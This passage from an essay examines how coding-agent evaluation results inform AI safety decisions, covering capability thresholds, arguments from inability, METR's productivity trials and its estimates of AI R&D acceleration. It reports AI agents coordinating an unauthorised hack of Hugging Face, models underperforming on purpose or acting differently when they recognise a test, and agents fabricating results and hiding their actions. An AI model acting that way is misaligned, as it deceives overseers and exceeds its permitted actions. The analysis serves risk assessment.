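Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluations with newer models and more papers, which could help settle the dispute. If the original authors begin to accept the agents' work, the argument that models lack research judgment will be as outdated as the 2.5% figure. If they keep rejecting papers by models that can solve famous open problems, the gap between problem-solving and research judgment will be hard to deny. The test would be fairer if it included a capable human researcher who was new to the question and had the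 same six days and budget.

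## What failures show about risk

People also use failed coding tasks as evidence about safety. They reason that if an agent can't migrate a billing service, it can't be very dangerous. AI companies rely on a more careful version of this argument when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Coding scores in safety decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for model abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks three areas, which The Decoder lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. If a model reaches High, OpenAI doesn't release it until the risks are sufficiently reduced. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

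Coding ability matters in two of the three areas, because breaking into computers and running AI experiments both involve a lot of programming. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI says capabilities should be measured accurately partly because the measurements inform decisions under the framework. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent *safety cases*, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

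Suppose a company adds safeguards once an agent scores 50% on a set of security tasks. One agent completes 60% of them correctly, but overly strict tests reject a fifth of its correct work. It scores 48%, so the company releases it without safeguards. Another agent completes only 45% correctly, but lenient tests accept 15% of its faulty work. It scores 53%, so the company adds safeguards the agent doesn't need yet. The first mistake could put a dangerous model into people's hands, while the second costs money and delays a product.

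Missing a dangerous ability is much worse than wrongly concluding that a model has one, so it makes sense to act once nobody can show that the ability is absent. OpenAI did this with its model Astra. It first announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and after more tests it concluded that the model met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 1 September 2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

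The company that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold also profits from selling the model. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity capabilities, but the model's safety documentation named no outside organisation that tested its capability for self-improvement.

### The argument from inability

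Written out in full, the argument that a model is safe because it failed has five premises:

1. The model failed the tests.
2. The evaluators brought out its full ability.
3. The tests cover the skills that the harm requires.
4. The harm requires reliable success.
5. The result will still hold when evaluators next check.

Therefore the model cannot cause the harm before the next check.

Faulty tests can make the first premise false, and a weak harness, a small budget or deliberate underperformance can make the second false. Elicitation deserves more effort in a risk assessment than in a product comparison, because a well-funded criminal group might try harder than the evaluators did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the improved automated monitors METR uses to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform.

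The third premise failed in a real case. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before it could do all of the research.

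METR also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations had found the model incapable of such research and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The second reason is weaker, since a company that had automated its research might well not disclose it.

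### One success or many

An agent with a very low success rate may fail every attempt in testing, but some harms require only one success. Someone trying to break into a company's network, for example, can have the agent try thousands of times.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 100 test attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost 100% |
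| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 39% |

These figures are calculated as if attempts were independent and failures had no consequences. In practice, a failed attack may alert the defenders. If each failure had a 1% chance of getting the attacker permanently shut out, an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would get in before being shut out only about 9% of the time. A low solve rate is therefore more reassuring when failures are easy to notice than when an attacker can retry in private, for instance on a copy of the target's software.

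Other harms require an agent to keep succeeding for a long time. An agent running a large fraud by itself would have to keep its accounts and stories consistent for months, and one slip could expose it. For harms like this, poor results on long chains of tasks are evidence of safety. The evidence is weaker if a person works alongside the agent and repairs its mistakes.

### Misuse and unsanctioned action

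When a person misuses an agent, the person supplies the harmful goal, so the risk depends mainly on whether the agent is able to carry it out and whether it refuses. An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

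After the break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if it didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. He had a good point, because an evaluation estimates what agents could do outside the test. When agents do something serious there, the incident should outweigh a reassuring score.

Coding scores also don't measure how likely a model is to take unsanctioned action. METR's progress report distinguishes a model's capability from its *propensity*, meaning what it is likely to do in practice. Propensity is hard to test because models may behave better when they recognise a test. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but isn't sure they are feasible. Until such tests work, a coding score, high or low, can't show whether an agent will attack anyone or respect its limits.

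### Developers with and without AI

AI that speeds up AI research could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. An agent could have this effect even if it would fail any test of completing a whole research project. Suppose programming takes up 70% of a researcher's time, and an agent makes that part five times faster but is useless for the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 44 (30 + 14), so the researcher is about 2.3 times as fast.

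METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 to measure the speed-up from AI. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalls that cleaning up the same simple faults in the AI's code often took back some of the time it had saved.

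The result is now history, though people still cite it as evidence that coding agents don't help. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. In an update from February 2026, METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
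| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second trial's results unreliable because agents had become so useful that fewer developers would work without them. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work without AI.

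Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a milder version of this pattern. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But a reanalysis can't recover data on tasks that developers never submitted. Agents also made task times harder to measure, because some developers worked on another task while an agent was running and couldn't say how long each one had taken.

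Other measures of productivity have their own problems. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR has tentative reasons to think even these estimates are too high. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the eightfold increase still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

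### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving instead of how long its engineers took. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

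The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

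Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Yet *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR understood that AI could not make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. If both findings are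 right, AI has contributed to a large acceleration while still failing at the most important work, a possibility that Anthropic's February argument overlooked.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. These facts make METR's judgment more credible, but they don't replace the evidence.

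The uncertainty matters because the estimate is very close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

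Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold of two, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be on either side. The precautions for crossing the threshold should therefore begin well before the best estimate reaches it.

### Results that expire

The assessment also bears on whether a failed test will still be informative at the next check. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, one level below the rating it later gave Astra. The earlier rating may have been correct, but assuming that the next model would get the same one would have been a mistake.

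A developer can allow for growth in capability between evaluations by setting a warning threshold below the level of danger. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. If evaluators check every six months, and a harm becomes possible at a horizon of 100 hours, the warning should come at about 30 hours. The margin should be larger if the developer uses its models internally before evaluating them.

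METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a warning threshold is useful only if a model reaches it while the risk is still low.

### From rising scores to imminent danger

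Some people instead infer imminent danger from rising scores. *METR Time Horizons* took a tenfold annual rise in time horizons as a sign that artificial general intelligence was perhaps three years away. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extrapolates METR's findings to suggest that full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI without people, may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz expects that it would probably go very badly.

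This inference also holds only if the scores reflect real ability, that ability extends to the skills the harm requires, and the trend continues. Either someone must have a reason to use the model for harm or the model must act harmfully by itself, and the safeguards must fail.

Copied answers and lenient tests can make progress look faster than it is. Scores can also understate progress, because a model already close to 100% has little room to show further improvement. METR notes that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone could suggest a steady pace with one jump at Claude Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are added.

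Generalizing from well-specified tasks to all other tasks is harder to justify. METR gives this as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration, since progress on messy work may not have sped up as much.

Recent evidence favours those who worry that the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. Growth had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

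Cotra has the most explicit argument for expecting progress to compound. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, she estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments, and she assumes that the two matter equally. With the compute for experiments held fixed, this gives

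speed-up in algorithms = (speed-up in labour)^0.5.

AI must therefore be multiplying researchers' labour by 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. As models improve, she expects them to multiply labour further, which would produce better models faster still.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 0.7, so that labour mattered more than experiments, the multiplier would be only 2.7 to 4.8. The formula also has diminishing returns to labour. With an exponent of 0.5, each further doubling in the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour. Progress would compound only if better models supplied that labour faster than new ideas became harder to find, and the public evidence doesn't show whether they would.

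Self-reports are not strong evidence for the high multipliers either. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff's informal estimates of about 12 are close to hers. But earlier in the year, when staff were reporting a factor of four, Redwood Research judged it very unlikely, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

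Rising scores are therefore a good reason to check models more often and prepare safeguards early, but they don't reliably predict the year of a disaster. METR judged that the risk from the July models was still low, even though scores had been rising quickly. Waiting for proof of danger would be unwise, though, because safeguards take time to build and some harms can't be undone.

### Harm from unreliable agents

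When people depend on an agent's work, failure is itself the danger, and an argument from inability gives no comfort. Broken software can lose data, expose private records or stop a service that people need. The number of faults that reach users depends on three things:

faults that reach users = jobs × failure rate × share of failures that nobody catches.

A better agent can do more harm if people check its work less. Suppose an agent fails 30% of 1,000 jobs, and careful reviewers catch nine in ten of the failures, so 30 reach users. Its successor fails only 8% of the same number of jobs, so the reviewers relax and catch half of the failures, and 40 reach users. The total will be higher still if the company gives the better agent more work.

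False reports of success make such faults harder to catch. Many probably come from agents trusting their own inadequate tests, but some are deliberate. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by fabricating results and hiding what they had done. Without the total number of jobs, the rate of such incidents is unknown. Fabricated results are especially worrying at an AI company, where an agent might report that a new model had passed a safety test that nobody ran.

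The damage a fault does also depends on how soon someone notices it and whether they can undo its effects. If the new billing service sent no invoices, customers would lose little, and the company would probably notice when the money stopped coming in. If the service instead showed customers one another's addresses, the company might not notice for months, and restoring the old version wouldn't make the addresses private again.

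The failed billing migration is direct evidence about the risk of relying on this agent, but weak evidence about whether the same model could help someone break into a network. The developer can limit the damage from another failure by keeping the old service ready and moving 100 customers to the new one first. But if a fault affects one customer in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that none of those 100 will have it. Before she moves everyone, she should compare a full month of unsent invoices from both versions.
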